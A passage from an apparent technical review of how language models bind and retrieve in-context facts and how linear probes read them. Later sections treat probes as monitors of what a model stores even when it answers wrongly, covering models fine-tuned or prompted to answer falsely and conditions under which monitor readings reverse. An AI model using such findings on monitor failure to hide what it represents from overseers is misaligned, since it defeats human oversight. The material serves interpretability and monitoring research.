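A model that stores every fact but can access each one only 60% of the time has the same recall as a model that stores 60% of the facts and can always access them. Addresses that are too similar in the query state would make access fail, while indistinct order labels in the list would damage the stored link itself. Either problem would make facts in the middle of the list harder to recall.

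Ravulapalli and Chadha's regression on errors also included how much the stored vectors for different entities overlapped. Overlap hardly improved the prediction once they accounted for the fact's place. This is evidence against the model confusing entities because their stored vectors are too similar. But those vectors come from tokens before the attributes, so the links stored at the attributes could still be faulty. To locate the problem, an experimenter could take questions that the model gets wrong, sharpen either the address in the query state or the order label at the attribute, and see which edit restores the right answer.

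## How the model's position encoding changes what it relies on

Almost every experiment described so far used models that apply RoPE the same way in every layer. Many newer models are *hybrids*, whose layers don't all encode position the same way. To see whether this changes how models retrieve facts, Enouen and Galhotra ran the patching test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues on 22 open models. In this test, retrieval by order, by name and by direct pointer each lead to a different answer. The hybrids relied less on order of mention.

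### Hybrid position encodings

Most hybrids also mix local and global attention layers. In a local layer, each token attends only to a window of recent tokens, which reduces the compute needed for long prompts. In a global layer, each token attends to all earlier tokens. Designers usually keep ordinary RoPE in the local layers and weaken or remove it in the global ones.

| Model family | Layers with ordinary RoPE | Remaining layers | Local window |
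|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 5 of 6, base 10,000 | RoPE, base 1 million | 1,024 tokens |
| Gemma 4 | 4 of 5 or 5 of 6, base 10,000 | p-RoPE, base 1 million | 512 or 1,024 tokens |
| Command R7B | 3 of 4 | NoPE | 4,096 tokens |
| SmolLM3 | 3 of 4 | NoPE | None |

The base is a constant that sets RoPE's rotation speeds. Raising it from 10,000 to 1 million makes the slowest coordinate pairs turn about a hundred times more slowly, so their angles depend even less on the distance between two tokens. p-RoPE doesn't rotate the slowest pairs at all. Gemma 2 also alternates local and global layers, but it uses the same RoPE in both, so it counts as a uniform model.

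### One ratio for 22 models

The test used lists of twenty groups of facts, with 1,000 patches for each of 29 combinations of task and question. If P, L and R are the shares of answers that match the positional, lexical and reflexive predictions, the *positional ratio* is

`r = P / (L + R)`

For Command R7B, this ratio is 21.8 / (23.8 + 17.5) = 0.53. A ratio of 1 would mean that order and content determined the same number of answers. The table gives the percentages for six of the models.

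| Model | Type | P | L | R | Other answer | No effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Uniform | 46.0 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 7.3 | 1.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Uniform | 29.1 | 21.9 | 21.7 | 25.4 | 1.9 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Uniform | 24.1 | 23.1 | 17.4 | 27.4 | 8.0 | 0.59 |
| Command R7B | Hybrid | 21.8 | 23.8 | 17.5 | 30.8 | 6.1 | 0.53 |
| SmolLM3 3B | Hybrid | 18.6 | 16.1 | 21.9 | 40.6 | 2.7 | 0.49 |
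| Gemma 4 2B | Hybrid | 17.1 | 33.1 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 3.0 | 0.28 |

The ratio was at least 0.59 in all thirteen uniform models and at most 0.53 in all nine hybrids. The positional mechanism was also the most common of the three in every uniform model and in none of the hybrids. Still, in nine of the uniform models, the two content-based mechanisms together produced more answers than the positional mechanism did.

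The separation is less clean than it looks, because P leaves out near misses, as in the original test, and these reflect a blurred sense of order. If we count every "other answer" as positional, which surely overcorrects, Command R7B's ratio rises to 1.27 and SmolLM3's to 1.56, both above Gemma 2 9B's 1.25. The seven Gemma hybrids still stay below all the uniform models. Command R7B and SmolLM3 are the only models with NoPE layers, so this result fits poorly with the idea that the shift comes from removing position information.

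Seven of the nine hybrids come from one developer, and the models differ in size and training data as well as architecture. The separation also doesn't hold on every task. The comparison therefore shows a strong association, but we can't tell from it which design choice is responsible.

### Three models that differ in one choice

For the causal question, Enouen and Galhotra used three models that Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had trained from scratch in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*. Each has 665 million parameters and 30 layers. All three were trained the same way, on 100 billion tokens in texts of up to 16,000 tokens and then on another 5 billion in texts of up to 32,000.

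The *full-attention* model uses global attention and RoPE in every layer. The *windowed* model replaces every second layer with a local one that has a 128-token window, and keeps RoPE throughout. The *hybrid* is the windowed model without RoPE in its global layers.

Qiao and colleagues built the hybrid to improve long-range retrieval. When they limited the global layers of smaller models to about 2,000 tokens, the models became much worse at predicting words that depend on distant text. Limiting the other layers made little difference. Since the global layers did nearly all the long-range retrieval, the researchers focused on improving them, and earlier work suggested that removing RoPE would help.

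Enouen and Galhotra ran 10,000 patches per model on the task about objects in boxes.

| Model | Positional | Lexical | Ratio after 16K training | Ratio after 32K training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-attention | 17.6% | 56.6% | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Windowed | 19.4% | 46.6% | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Hybrid | 10.0% | 68.6% | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The percentages are for the 16K models. Adding local layers didn't lower the ratio, but removing RoPE from the global layers lowered it to about half that of the full-attention model. The windowed model and the hybrid differ only in whether their global layers use RoPE, so comparing them is evidence that removing RoPE caused the drop. The comparison across the 22 models couldn't support a causal claim. This task favours the lexical mechanism, so the ratios are low even with RoPE in every layer and aren't comparable with those in the previous table.

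With so many patches, sampling error is tiny, but each design was trained only once, so we don't know how much the ratio would vary between runs of the same design. Even within one run it can change a lot, as when the windowed model's ratio fell from 0.40 to 0.27 during the last 5% of training. The comparison also lacks a model with NoPE in half its layers and full attention in all of them, as in SmolLM3. Without one, we can't rule out that removing RoPE matters only when the layers that keep it are local.

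Three of the models combine attention with recurrent layers, which carry a running summary of the text. One of them, Granite-4.0-H 1B, has no position encoding in its attention layers, yet its ratio is 0.60, just above the lowest ratio among the uniform models. Its recurrent layers may supply the missing information about order, so the result for NoPE with local attention may not extend to designs such as Kimi K3.

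### Order becomes harder to read from the stored facts

To see what had changed inside the three models, Enouen and Galhotra trained linear probes on the activations at the twenty box names, where the models store the facts. One probe predicted the fact's place in the list, and the other predicted the object in the box.

| Model (16K training) | Place in the list | Object in the box |
|---|---|---|
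| Full-attention | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Windowed | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| Hybrid | 82.7% | 99.4% |

Guessing would be right 5% of the time for the place and about 1% for the object. The hybrid's record of content is as good as the others', but its record of order is worse. The researchers suggest that the hybrid has trouble learning ordering IDs because the layers with position information attend only to nearby text, and the layers that attend to the whole text have no position encoding. The model learns to rely more on content because its record of order is less reliable.

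This explanation is plausible, but the list is short. At about seven tokens per fact, as counted earlier, twenty facts take up about 140 tokens, so a 128-token window covers nearly all of them. The local layers could track order across the list if they had learned to. If the explanation is right, the problem must arise in training, where texts are much longer. Enouen and Galhotra predict that smaller windows cause a stronger shift towards content, but they have not tested this.

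It may seem odd that the hybrid retains so much order at all. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, offer a partial explanation. Suppose a local layer with a window of w tokens spreads its attention evenly, so that its output at each token is an average over the last w tokens. Two outputs d tokens apart then share w − d of their w terms. If the averaged vectors are unrelated and equally long, the cosine between the outputs is

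`1 − d/w` for d up to w, and 0 beyond that

With a 128-token window, the outputs at neighbouring seven-token facts have a cosine similarity of 0.95, which falls to 0.45 for facts ten apart. A later global layer can therefore use similarity to estimate distance, even without position encoding. A model with only global NoPE layers has a much weaker signal, because at token 1,000 the averages for two tokens ten places apart share 99% of their terms.

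In trained models with 350 million parameters, Dawes and colleagues found that attention scores in the NoPE layers favoured nearby tokens. This preference was weak before training and emerged early in training. They also cite earlier work in which probes could not recover absolute position from such hybrid models. If that also holds for short lists, the probe in the box task was detecting order of mention rather than token index. The task could not separate the two because its facts were uniformly worded.

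### Several targets or similar keys

After 16K training, the hybrid averaged 58.3 on RULER, a benchmark that hides pieces of information in long texts, and the full-attention model averaged 47.1. Enouen and Galhotra show that the hybrid did worse on some tasks despite its higher average. They also wrote their own task, in which the text contains four numbers, each with a key made of four hyphenated words, and the model must give the number for one key. The keys share between zero and three words.

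| Task (16K training, % correct) | Full-attention | Windowed | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return all the values of one key | 35.0 | 44.0 | 80.8 |
| Return the values of several keys | 35.0 | 38.4 | 85.7 |
| Choose among four keys, no shared words | 97.0 | 92.6 | 88.2 |
| One shared word | 90.8 | 80.4 | 73.0 |
| Two shared words | 84.6 | 75.4 | 57.4 |
| Three shared words | 70.8 | 60.2 | 52.6 |

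The hybrid was far better at collecting several targets and worse at choosing among similar ones. Enouen and Galhotra attribute both results to its reliance on content, which helps a model find everything relevant but makes similar keys easier to confuse.

The link to the mechanisms is weaker than this suggests. To find a number by order, a model must first identify the fact the question is about, which it can do only by matching the key in the question with the one in the text. Similar keys should therefore cause errors in positional retrieval too. The windowed model also did worse than the full-attention model, although its ratio was no lower. One of the hybrid's largest gains on RULER came from a task with several competing keys.

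The error types support their account better. After 32K training, with two shared words, the full-attention model returned the number for a wrong key in about 15% of all cases, the windowed model in 22% and the hybrid in 44%. Many of the windowed model's other errors were repetitive text.

A hybrid model should have little trouble finding Ann's tea after that fact is moved if nobody else in the prompt has a similar name. If the prompt also mentions Anna and Anne, the model has weaker information about order to help tell the names apart.

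### Heads that follow places and heads that follow words

A model's overall ratio doesn't show what its individual attention heads do. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) classifies heads by how their attention responds when earlier tokens swap positions. A head is *positional* if it keeps attending to the same positions and *symbolic* if its attention follows the tokens.

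Suppose a head attends from the question mark to the three foods in the four-token prompt "tea jam figs ?", and we then swap "tea" and "figs".

| | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | tea 0.7 | jam 0.2 | figs 0.1 |
| After the swap, positional head | figs 0.7 | jam 0.2 | tea 0.1 |
| After the swap, symbolic head | figs 0.1 | jam 0.2 | tea 0.7 |

The positional head's pattern is invariant, and the symbolic head's is equivariant. To score a head, the researchers compare the attention weights at the two swapped places, here (0.7, 0.1), with the weights at those places after the swap. The positional score is the cosine between the two pairs, and the symbolic score is the same cosine with the original pair reversed. The positional head in the table scores 1 and 0.28, and the symbolic head 0.28 and 1. The full score averages over many swaps, giving more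 weight to swaps between places with very different attention.

A head can't be both fully positional and fully symbolic unless it spreads its attention evenly. Let s(x, j) be its score for word x at place j. If the head is fully positional, the score doesn't depend on the word, so s(tea, 1) = s(figs, 1), and if it is also fully symbolic, the score doesn't depend on the place, so s(figs, 1) = s(figs, 3). Together these give s(tea, 1) = s(figs, 3), and the same argument works for any two places.

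A NoPE head is always symbolic by this definition, because its score doesn't use j. It can still retrieve by order of mention, because the definition moves the head's input vectors along with anything earlier layers have written into them. If the vector at "tea" contains the ordering ID "first" and the head attends to that ID, it will still attend to the vector after it moves to third place. The head is then symbolic in the sense of Urrutia and colleagues but contributes to what Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the positional mechanism. Feng and Steinhardt would call such a binding position independent.

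The researchers scored the attention heads of Gemma 2 2B on a list of 256 people and their favourite colours. Heads in early layers tended to be positional and heads in late layers symbolic. We might expect this from a model that first uses token positions to build labels and later matches the labels, though the scores don't show what the heads match. Symbolic behaviour came mostly from RoPE's slow coordinate pairs, and positional behaviour from moderately fast ones. The fastest pairs often scored high on both measures, a sign of nearly even attention.

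### Training on places and on letters

In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to see when each kind of head appears. The networks had twelve layers with one RoPE head per layer, and the training sequences were 17 tokens long.

In the number task, the last token is the number of places to count back. After "a z b y c x d w 5", the answer is "y". In the letter task, the last token gives a letter to look for, so after "a4 b3 c2 d1 fc", the answer is "c2". Harder versions chain up to four such steps, and each token found gives the next instruction.

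In both tasks, accuracy reached its maximum only once the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. The letter task needed only symbolic heads, while the number task needed positional heads to count back and symbolic heads to carry the result through the remaining layers. The network learned one-step number problems first and longer chains later, as more positional heads formed, but it learned letter chains of all lengths at about the same time.

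The researchers then added tokens that the network could ignore to the start of the sequence. The letter network stayed above 90% accuracy up to 850 tokens, about fifty times the training length. The number network could handle almost no extra length.

Their explanation concerns the gap between a head's highest attention score and its second highest. Suppose a positional head uses one rotation speed θ. Its score for a token t places from the target is then proportional to cos(tθ), which comes close to its maximum whenever tθ is close to a whole number of turns. Among the first n multiples of any angle, at least one lies within 2π/n of a full turn, so for a sequence of n tokens the gap is at most

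`2π²/n²`

The counting heads in the trained network had an average speed of about 0.87 radians per token, so 29 tokens make almost exactly four turns. A head attending five places back can therefore hardly distinguish its target from the token 34 places back. The training sequences were too short to contain such a token, but longer sequences can contain one.

For a symbolic head that separates A letters by angle, the corresponding bound is

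`1 − cos(2π/A − nθ)`

Without rotation (θ = 0), the symbolic bound doesn't depend on length. With the paper's values of eight letters and θ = 0.0027, it falls only from 0.26 at 17 tokens to 0.13 at 100, while the positional bound falls from 0.07 to 0.002. The symbolic bound reaches zero near 291 tokens, but the trained network still worked well at that length. The formula captures the contrast between the tasks but predicts the actual length limit poorly, probably because a real head combines several rotation speeds.

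Urrutia and colleagues found the same contrast in three commercial models, which they told to answer one-step problems without reasoning first.

| Tokens before the question | GPT 5.4, number / letter | GPT 5.5, number / letter | Claude Sonnet 3.7, number / letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 98% / 96% | 55% / 87% | 40% / 92% |
| 32 | 45% / 99% | 23% / 96% | 15% / 88% |
| 100 | 8% / 85% | 7% / 66% | 6% / 86% |
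| 300 | 6% / 40% | 4% / 50% | 5% / 80% |

The selection of models favours this result, because a model had to score at least 85% on the letter task at 16 tokens to be included, but didn't need a minimum score on the number task. Only GPT 5.4 was good at the number task to begin with, so its steep decline is the most informative. The number task also requires an exact count of tokens, which the models' ordering IDs don't seem to involve, so a model's failure on it at longer lengths is weak evidence of whether the model can find "the food in the second fact".

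### Why a rule about distance carries over to longer prompts

These results seem to conflict with the common finding that relative encodings such as RoPE work better on longer prompts than learned absolute positions do. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) study that finding in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, using a network with a single attention head. The network must always copy the token K places before the last one. They trained it on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens and tested it on sequences of up to 48.

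For K = 1, the RoPE network's accuracy fell only from 100% to 83% at 48 tokens. With learned absolute positions, accuracy dropped to about 7% as soon as the sequences exceeded the training length, when guessing would give 5%. This happens because the vectors for positions beyond 16 are never trained, and the head keeps attending to some fixed position within the training range. In a RoPE network, the attention score depends on distance, and three places back is the same distance in a sequence of any length.

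RoPE doesn't guarantee that the head pays enough attention to the right token. Each added token takes a little of the attention, so the target's weight at length L is

`a(L) = 1 / (1 + (L − 1) q)`

where q is the average attention given to another token, relative to the target. With the values fitted for K = 3, the weight falls from about 0.87 at 16 tokens to 0.69 at 48. That was still enough for almost perfect accuracy. A network with two layers and four heads per layer behaved similarly, with 100% accuracy for RoPE at 48 tokens and 37% for absolute positions.

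In Singh and colleagues' experiment, attention heads had to select one short, fixed distance, and they combined many rotation speeds, which rarely complete full turns together. The number task requires a head to select many different distances. This may be why RoPE succeeded in one experiment and failed in the other, although nobody has tested both tasks in the same network.

Handling longer prompts is also different from handling a moved fact. A head that always attends three tokens back follows the same rule in a prompt of any length, but it attends to the wrong word if we insert filler between the fact and the question. A head that looks for Ann's name works in both cases.

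### Does less use of order mean more independent storage?

The 22-model comparison suggests that hybrids use the same three mechanisms as uniform RoPE models, but in different proportions. A statement such as "models retrieve mainly by order in short lists" should therefore specify the kind of model.

Zhou's experiments included one hybrid model, Gemma 3 4B. Adding an ordinal vector produced the intended answer more often in Gemma than in the uniform Llama 3.1 8B, although Gemma has the lower positional ratio (0.48 against 0.59). A model's reliance on order when order competes with content is evidently different from its ability to follow order supplied by an edit.

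A lower ratio also doesn't show that a model stores its facts more independently of position, because the patch, like Zhou's edits, changes only activations after the question. In the controlled comparison, all three models recorded content equally well at the stored facts, and only the record of order got worse. The hybrid seems to have lost some order information without gaining a new kind of binding. What remains of its ordering IDs should still change when a fact moves.

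Feng and Steinhardt's test changes only rotations, so it would reveal less about a hybrid. A global NoPE layer has no rotations to change, and a local layer can't attend to facts outside its window. For a distant fact, the hybrid would therefore pass the test regardless of what it had learned.

A better test would repeat Gur-Arieh and colleagues' patches at the box names in the three controlled models. If the hybrid's bindings depend less on order, patches from a reordered list should change its answers less often than they change the windowed model's, while patches from a list with exchanged objects should still change both models' answers.

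## Probes that must read the same fact in other places

A probe can help researchers find out how a model stores facts, but it could also serve as a monitor that reports what the model has recorded about each person in a prompt, even when the model's answers are wrong. Such a monitor would be of little use if it worked only when the sentences came in a particular order. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built one and tested it on text arranged differently from its training examples.

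The prompts give each of two people a country, a food and an occupation. A *propositional probe* should recover all six facts, such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy), from the activations alone. The main tests use Tulu-2-13b, a 40-layer version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to follow instructions.

### Reading the words, then pairing them

The probe first checks every token for names, countries, foods and occupations. Each word in its vocabulary has a vector, the mean activation for that word minus the mean over all words of the same kind. The probe outputs the word whose vector has the highest dot product with the activation at layer 20, or nothing if every product is below a threshold.

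It then has to decide whose country, food or occupation it has found. It compares the activation at the attribute with the activation at each name and picks the name with the highest *binding similarity*. For two tokens with activations Z_s and Z_t at layer 15, this is

`d(Z_s, Z_t) = Z_s^T U S² U^T Z_t`

where U contains 50 of the 5,120 directions in activation space and S weights them. This rule doesn't mention where the tokens stand, so the probe should work in any arrangement in which bound words are similar along these directions.

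To find the directions, Feng and colleagues used binding IDs, the labels that a name and its attribute share. In a prompt about two people and their countries, they moved both names' labels to the midpoint between them, and did the same for the countries. The model could then only guess who lives where. Next they added a vector x to the first name and subtracted it from the second, and did the same with a vector y for the countries. Let F(x, y) be the average probability of the right country over questions about both people. Changing only the names can't help, because the countries' labels are still identical, so the simplest form F can take is

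`F(x, y) = 0.5 + x^T H y`

H is the matrix of second derivatives of F, taken once with respect to x and once with respect to y. Its singular value decomposition ranks pairs of directions by how strongly they restore the binding, and the researchers kept the top 50. The derivatives cover the whole activation space, whereas a regression on labelled examples could find only directions along which those examples differ.

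### From templates to stories and Spanish

The training prompts followed a template ("Carol lives in Italy. Samuel lives in Japan. Carol likes to eat apples."). For the harder tests, GPT-3.5-turbo rewrote prompts like these as stories and translated the stories into Spanish. The table compares the probe with asking the model directly. Overlap is the number of facts in both the true set and the reported set, divided by the number in either.

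| | Templates | Stories | Spanish stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six facts right, probe | 97% | 55% | 26% |
| All six facts right, asking the model | 100% | 93% | 40% |
| Overlap, probe | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Overlap, asking the model | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

A probe that assigned every attribute to the same person would get three facts right and three wrong, for an overlap of 3/9, or 0.33. Replacing the 50 directions with random ones gave an overlap of 0.29 to 0.33.

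Much of the loss comes from misread words rather than wrong pairings. In the stories, the probe identified names correctly 99% of the time, foods 85%, countries 92% and occupations 88%. If these errors are independent, it read every word correctly in about 68% of stories and paired the words correctly in about four-fifths of those. The same calculation for Spanish gives 35% and three-quarters. The pairing therefore carries over from templates rather well. The researchers chose the thresholds using other stories and translations, which somewhat helped the probe read the words.

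### Which moves the tests include

Rewriting a prompt as a story changes distances, order and wording at once. Feng and colleagues also ran two tests that were better controlled, again with prompts about two people.

One test put extra words between a name and its country, as in "Alice, a dedicated advocate who cultivates rare plants, lives in Germany." The probe was as accurate with the extra words as without them.

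The other test changed the order of names and countries. The probe worked on "Alice and Bob live in France and Germany respectively" and on "Alice lives in France. Germany is where Bob lives." It also worked when "the former" and "the latter" replaced the names, as long as the countries came in the same order as their people. It often failed when the text introduced Alice and Bob and then continued, "The latter lives in Germany. The former lives in France," which puts the second person's country first. The probe got both pairings right in 44% of these cases, compared with 25% for independent guesses and 0% for matching the first country with the first name. In 78% of the failures, it assigned both countries to the same person. When the researchers required it to use each person once, it got 76% right.

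The binding directions therefore contain both the link stated in the text and some record of order, and the two can conflict. This fits the earlier finding that models mark objects and boxes by order even when the text doesn't relate them. The model's own answers also became unreliable in such arrangements. After "Alice, unlike Bob who lives in Germany, lives in France", it tended to name Alice as both the first and the second person in the text, so asking it for the facts failed almost completely.

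None of these tests moved a fact past many other facts or across hundreds of tokens. In a prompt with three people, the binding similarity did not clearly separate the second person from the third. The results therefore suggest that a probe can work despite changes in wording and short distances between two people's facts, but they don't show that it could find Ann's tea in a list of twenty such facts.

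### When the model answers wrongly

The researchers made the model unreliable in three ways. First, they put "Always answer the opposite." in front of the prompt. Asking the model then recovered all six facts from only 7% of the templates, while the probe still recovered them from 98%. A model must work out the right answer before it can give the opposite one, so this gap is less surprising than it sounds. The added sentence also moves every fact later in the prompt by the same number of tokens, which is an easy shift for a RoPE model.

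A harder test used a model fine-tuned to answer questions about Spanish text wrongly. Its answers had an overlap of 0, while the probe's overlap was 0.68, down from 0.78 before the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model evidently still stored most of the pairings, although the probe recovered all six facts from only 9% of the stories.

The third test used prompts that stated the genders of two people with different occupations, sometimes contradicting gender stereotypes. Both the probe and the model's answers were less accurate on the prompts that contradicted the stereotype, but the probe's accuracy fell much less. Stereotypes thus seem to affect both the stored binding and how the model uses it to answer. Dai and colleagues later repeated this comparison with their grid of entities and relations. On prompts that contradicted the stereotype, the grid gave better readings than the binding directions.

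### A different code for the previous character

Feng and colleagues read each fact at the tokens that state it. Later tokens can also contain information about Ann, perhaps in another form. Bogdan and Lindsey tested this in *Slot Machines* (2026) by giving Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in turn. Four sentences about each character implied one of 15 traits, such as "patient" or "brave", and they recorded the activation at the end of every sentence.

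At each of these tokens, their probe had to predict the trait of the current character and of every earlier one. It contains several linear classifiers, called *slots*, that can read the same traits from different directions. For the e-th character and an activation h, it predicts

`p_e = softmax(Σ_k α_k W_k^T h)`, where `α = softmax(R_e^T h)`

W_k is the classifier for slot k, and R_e sets the weight of each slot for that character. The probe learns both together, without a preset definition of what each slot represents. However, R_e does determine which place in the order of mention the probe reads.

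| Model | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% |

These averages look low because they include characters from many sentences earlier. Each prompt gives 144 combinations of token and character, of which 32 concern the current character and 28 the previous one. A probe that always read the current character correctly and guessed the rest would score 27%, close to the result for one slot. If it also always read the previous character correctly, it would score 46%, close to the result for two slots.

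The four-slot probe specialised in this way. One slot read the current character almost perfectly at all eight places in the list, and another read the previous character with high accuracy. Accuracy fell for more distant characters, except the first, whose trait remained readable late in the prompt.

The weights for the current and previous slots correlated at only 0.11, so the two slots read from largely different directions. The previous-character code also isn't just a rotated copy of the current-character code, because a rotation would preserve which traits have similar vectors, and the two patterns of similarity correlated at only 0.34.

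Adding Bob's description after Alice's doesn't change the activations at Alice's tokens. But Bob's tokens hold a second record of Alice's trait, encoded in a way that a probe trained on Alice's tokens would mostly miss. This record depends on order because it is in a slot for the previous character. If we put Cal between Alice and Bob, that slot should describe Cal.

### What the model uses each record for

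To find out what the two records do, Bogdan and Lindsey used short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." They copied activations from prompts with different names or traits and measured the effect on the answers.

The previous-character record helps the model answer questions about how characters relate. When asked who came after Alice, the model can attend to Bob's tokens because they mark Alice as the previous character. Patching this record raised the score of the name that matched the altered record. Patching only the keys had more effect than patching only the values, as we would expect if attention uses the record to find Bob.

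The record also helps the model detect conflicts between neighbours. When the researchers changed the activation at "cool" so that the previous character seemed uncool, the model became more likely to report opposite traits. This worked when they changed the input to the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, but not the keys and values.

Patching Alice's own tokens changed the answers to the direct questions "Is anyone tall?" and "What is the tall character's name?" Patching the record of her at Bob's tokens had virtually no effect on those answers, even though a probe could read the trait from Bob's tokens.

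The researchers also wrote sentences that put two bindings on one word, as in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food." Qwen3-32B chose the right object barely more often than chance, and several much larger models often failed, though Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded. When each fact had its own sentence, most models answered almost perfectly.

### Readings that reverse during a conversation

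A probe may also fail because the model's representation of a statement has changed. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained classifiers on Gemma 3 27B to tell factual answers from false ones. They presented yes/no questions with both possible answers and read the activation at "Yes" or "No". With φ for the classifier's score, they measured

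`margin = Σ [φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)]`

A negative margin means that the classifier rates the false answers as more factual.

A few turns in which the user announced "opposite day" made the margin negative, even for basic science questions. The classifier had probably learned to identify the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, so the new classifier had to work with and without the instruction.

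This classifier still failed in longer conversations. In one, the model appeared to make increasingly strange claims about chakras, and the margin for questions on that topic became negative. The margin stayed positive for general questions that came equally late in the prompt, so position alone can't explain the reversal, and the classifier evidently hadn't stopped working altogether. The model's accuracy also fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

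The researchers suggest that the model was playing a role. When they replayed an argument between two copies of a model about whether the copies were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Science fiction stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model seemed to have made the claims itself.

These classifiers measure factuality rather than binding, and they read the answer instead of the original fact, so the result doesn't imply that a model binds Ann's tea to Bob after a long conversation. But it does mean that a monitor could work perfectly on general questions and still give reversed readings on the topic under discussion.

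### Old probes in new sentences

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested probes on new templates. The probes classify two words as synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, or one word as more general or more specific than the other. Diera and Scherp trained the probes on sentences like "The word A relates to B", then tested them on "A occurs with B" and on the two words alone. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows.

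| Prompt | Mean accuracy over layers | Accuracy at best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Training templates | 72% | 84% |
| New template | 47% | 92% |
| Two words alone | 55% | 74% |

Diera and Scherp conclude that the information mostly survives a change of wording and that the probes are merely miscalibrated. That is possible, but the best layer is the one that happened to score highest on the test, so its accuracy overstates how well the probes work. Retraining the probes on the new template would be a better check.

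They also swapped the two words. The probe's output should be equivariant, changing from "more general" to "more specific" when "dog" and "animal" trade places. In Llama, the swap lowered accuracy from 88% to 81% for pairs that originally had the general word first, and from 89% to 65% for pairs that originally had the specific word first. Accuracy on unrelated pairs stayed at 91%. A probe can therefore recognise a relation without reliably identifying which word has which role. However, the model learned these relations in training, so the test provides little evidence about facts that appear only in the prompt.

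### A moved code or a lost fact

When a probe fails in a new place, the activation there may still encode the fact. Suppose an activation contains the unit vector u if Ann likes tea and −u if she likes jam. A probe takes the dot product of the activation with u and answers "tea" if the result is positive. The table shows what happens if moving the fact changes the activation in different ways.

| Activation after the move | Old probe | Old probe, new threshold | Retrained probe |
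|---|---|---|---|
| 3u added to both | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| u replaced by a perpendicular vector | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Signs reversed | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Difference removed | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, the scores become 4 and 2, so the probe always answers "tea", although the two cases are still perfectly separate. Diera and Scherp call this miscalibration. The second row resembles the current and previous slots, and the map of fruits whose subspace rotated when solved problems came before it. The activation has lost the fact only in the last row.

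Retraining a probe can't show whether a reversed reading comes from a reversed code or from a change in what the model represents. Lampinen and colleagues' general questions help distinguish the two, because a reversed code should have affected them too. A retrained probe can also succeed by learning a pattern in the prompts, such as foods that always appear in the same place.

Even when a probe has been retrained, its failure shows only that it can't read the fact at that token. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reports that the last token in Llama-3.1-70B doesn't hold the contents of all seven boxes in a prompt. The contents could still be at earlier tokens, where attention can retrieve them. The paper also warns that its accuracy measure can be misleadingly high for a probe that always answers "not present". If the objects are spread evenly over seven boxes, that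 answer is right six times out of seven for any one box.

### Training across places and testing the model's use

One way to make a probe less dependent on position is to train it on many positions. Enouen and Galhotra trained one probe to read the objects in lists of twenty boxes, using 20,000 examples from all twenty positions. They shuffled the objects between prompts so that a box's position gave no clue to its contents. Such a probe has to use the same set of directions to read the object anywhere in the list. Bogdan and Lindsey's current-character slot likewise used one set of directions to read traits at eight positions.

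Such training protects only against the variation it includes, as the classifiers trained on opposite-day prompts showed. A stricter test would leave some places out of the training data. Feng and colleagues came close to this with a causal test of their binding directions, which they had found using only two people. In prompts about three people, they swapped the parts of two names' activations that lay along those directions. With P for the projection onto the 50 directions, the edit was

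`Z_1 → (I − P) Z_1 + P Z_2` and `Z_2 → (I − P) Z_2 + P Z_1`

The model then swapped the two people's countries, including when one of them was the third person. Random directions never did this without also swapping the people themselves, so the model uses something along the original directions.

A causal test in one arrangement isn't enough either. The researchers also used gradient descent to find a subspace that exchanged the bindings of the first two people, but it failed to exchange those of the second and third. When they used it to pair names with attributes, the overlap on templates was only 0.35, about the same as for a random subspace. The 50 binding directions, by contrast, could exchange the second and third people's countries even though their similarity scores hardly distinguished the two people. Feng and colleagues suspect that some of the 50 directions are irrelevant to binding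 and add noise to the reading.

The conclusion also depends on which question the model is asked. Bogdan and Lindsey would have concluded that the model uses the previous-character record if they had asked only who came after Alice, and that it doesn't use the record if they had asked only who was tall. To check a probe for Ann's tea, we could train it on lists where her fact is in one of the first seven places, test it on lists where her fact is eighth, and retrain it on those if it fails. We could then swap what it reads at "tea" and "jam" in those lists and see whether the model changes its answer to "What does Ann like?"
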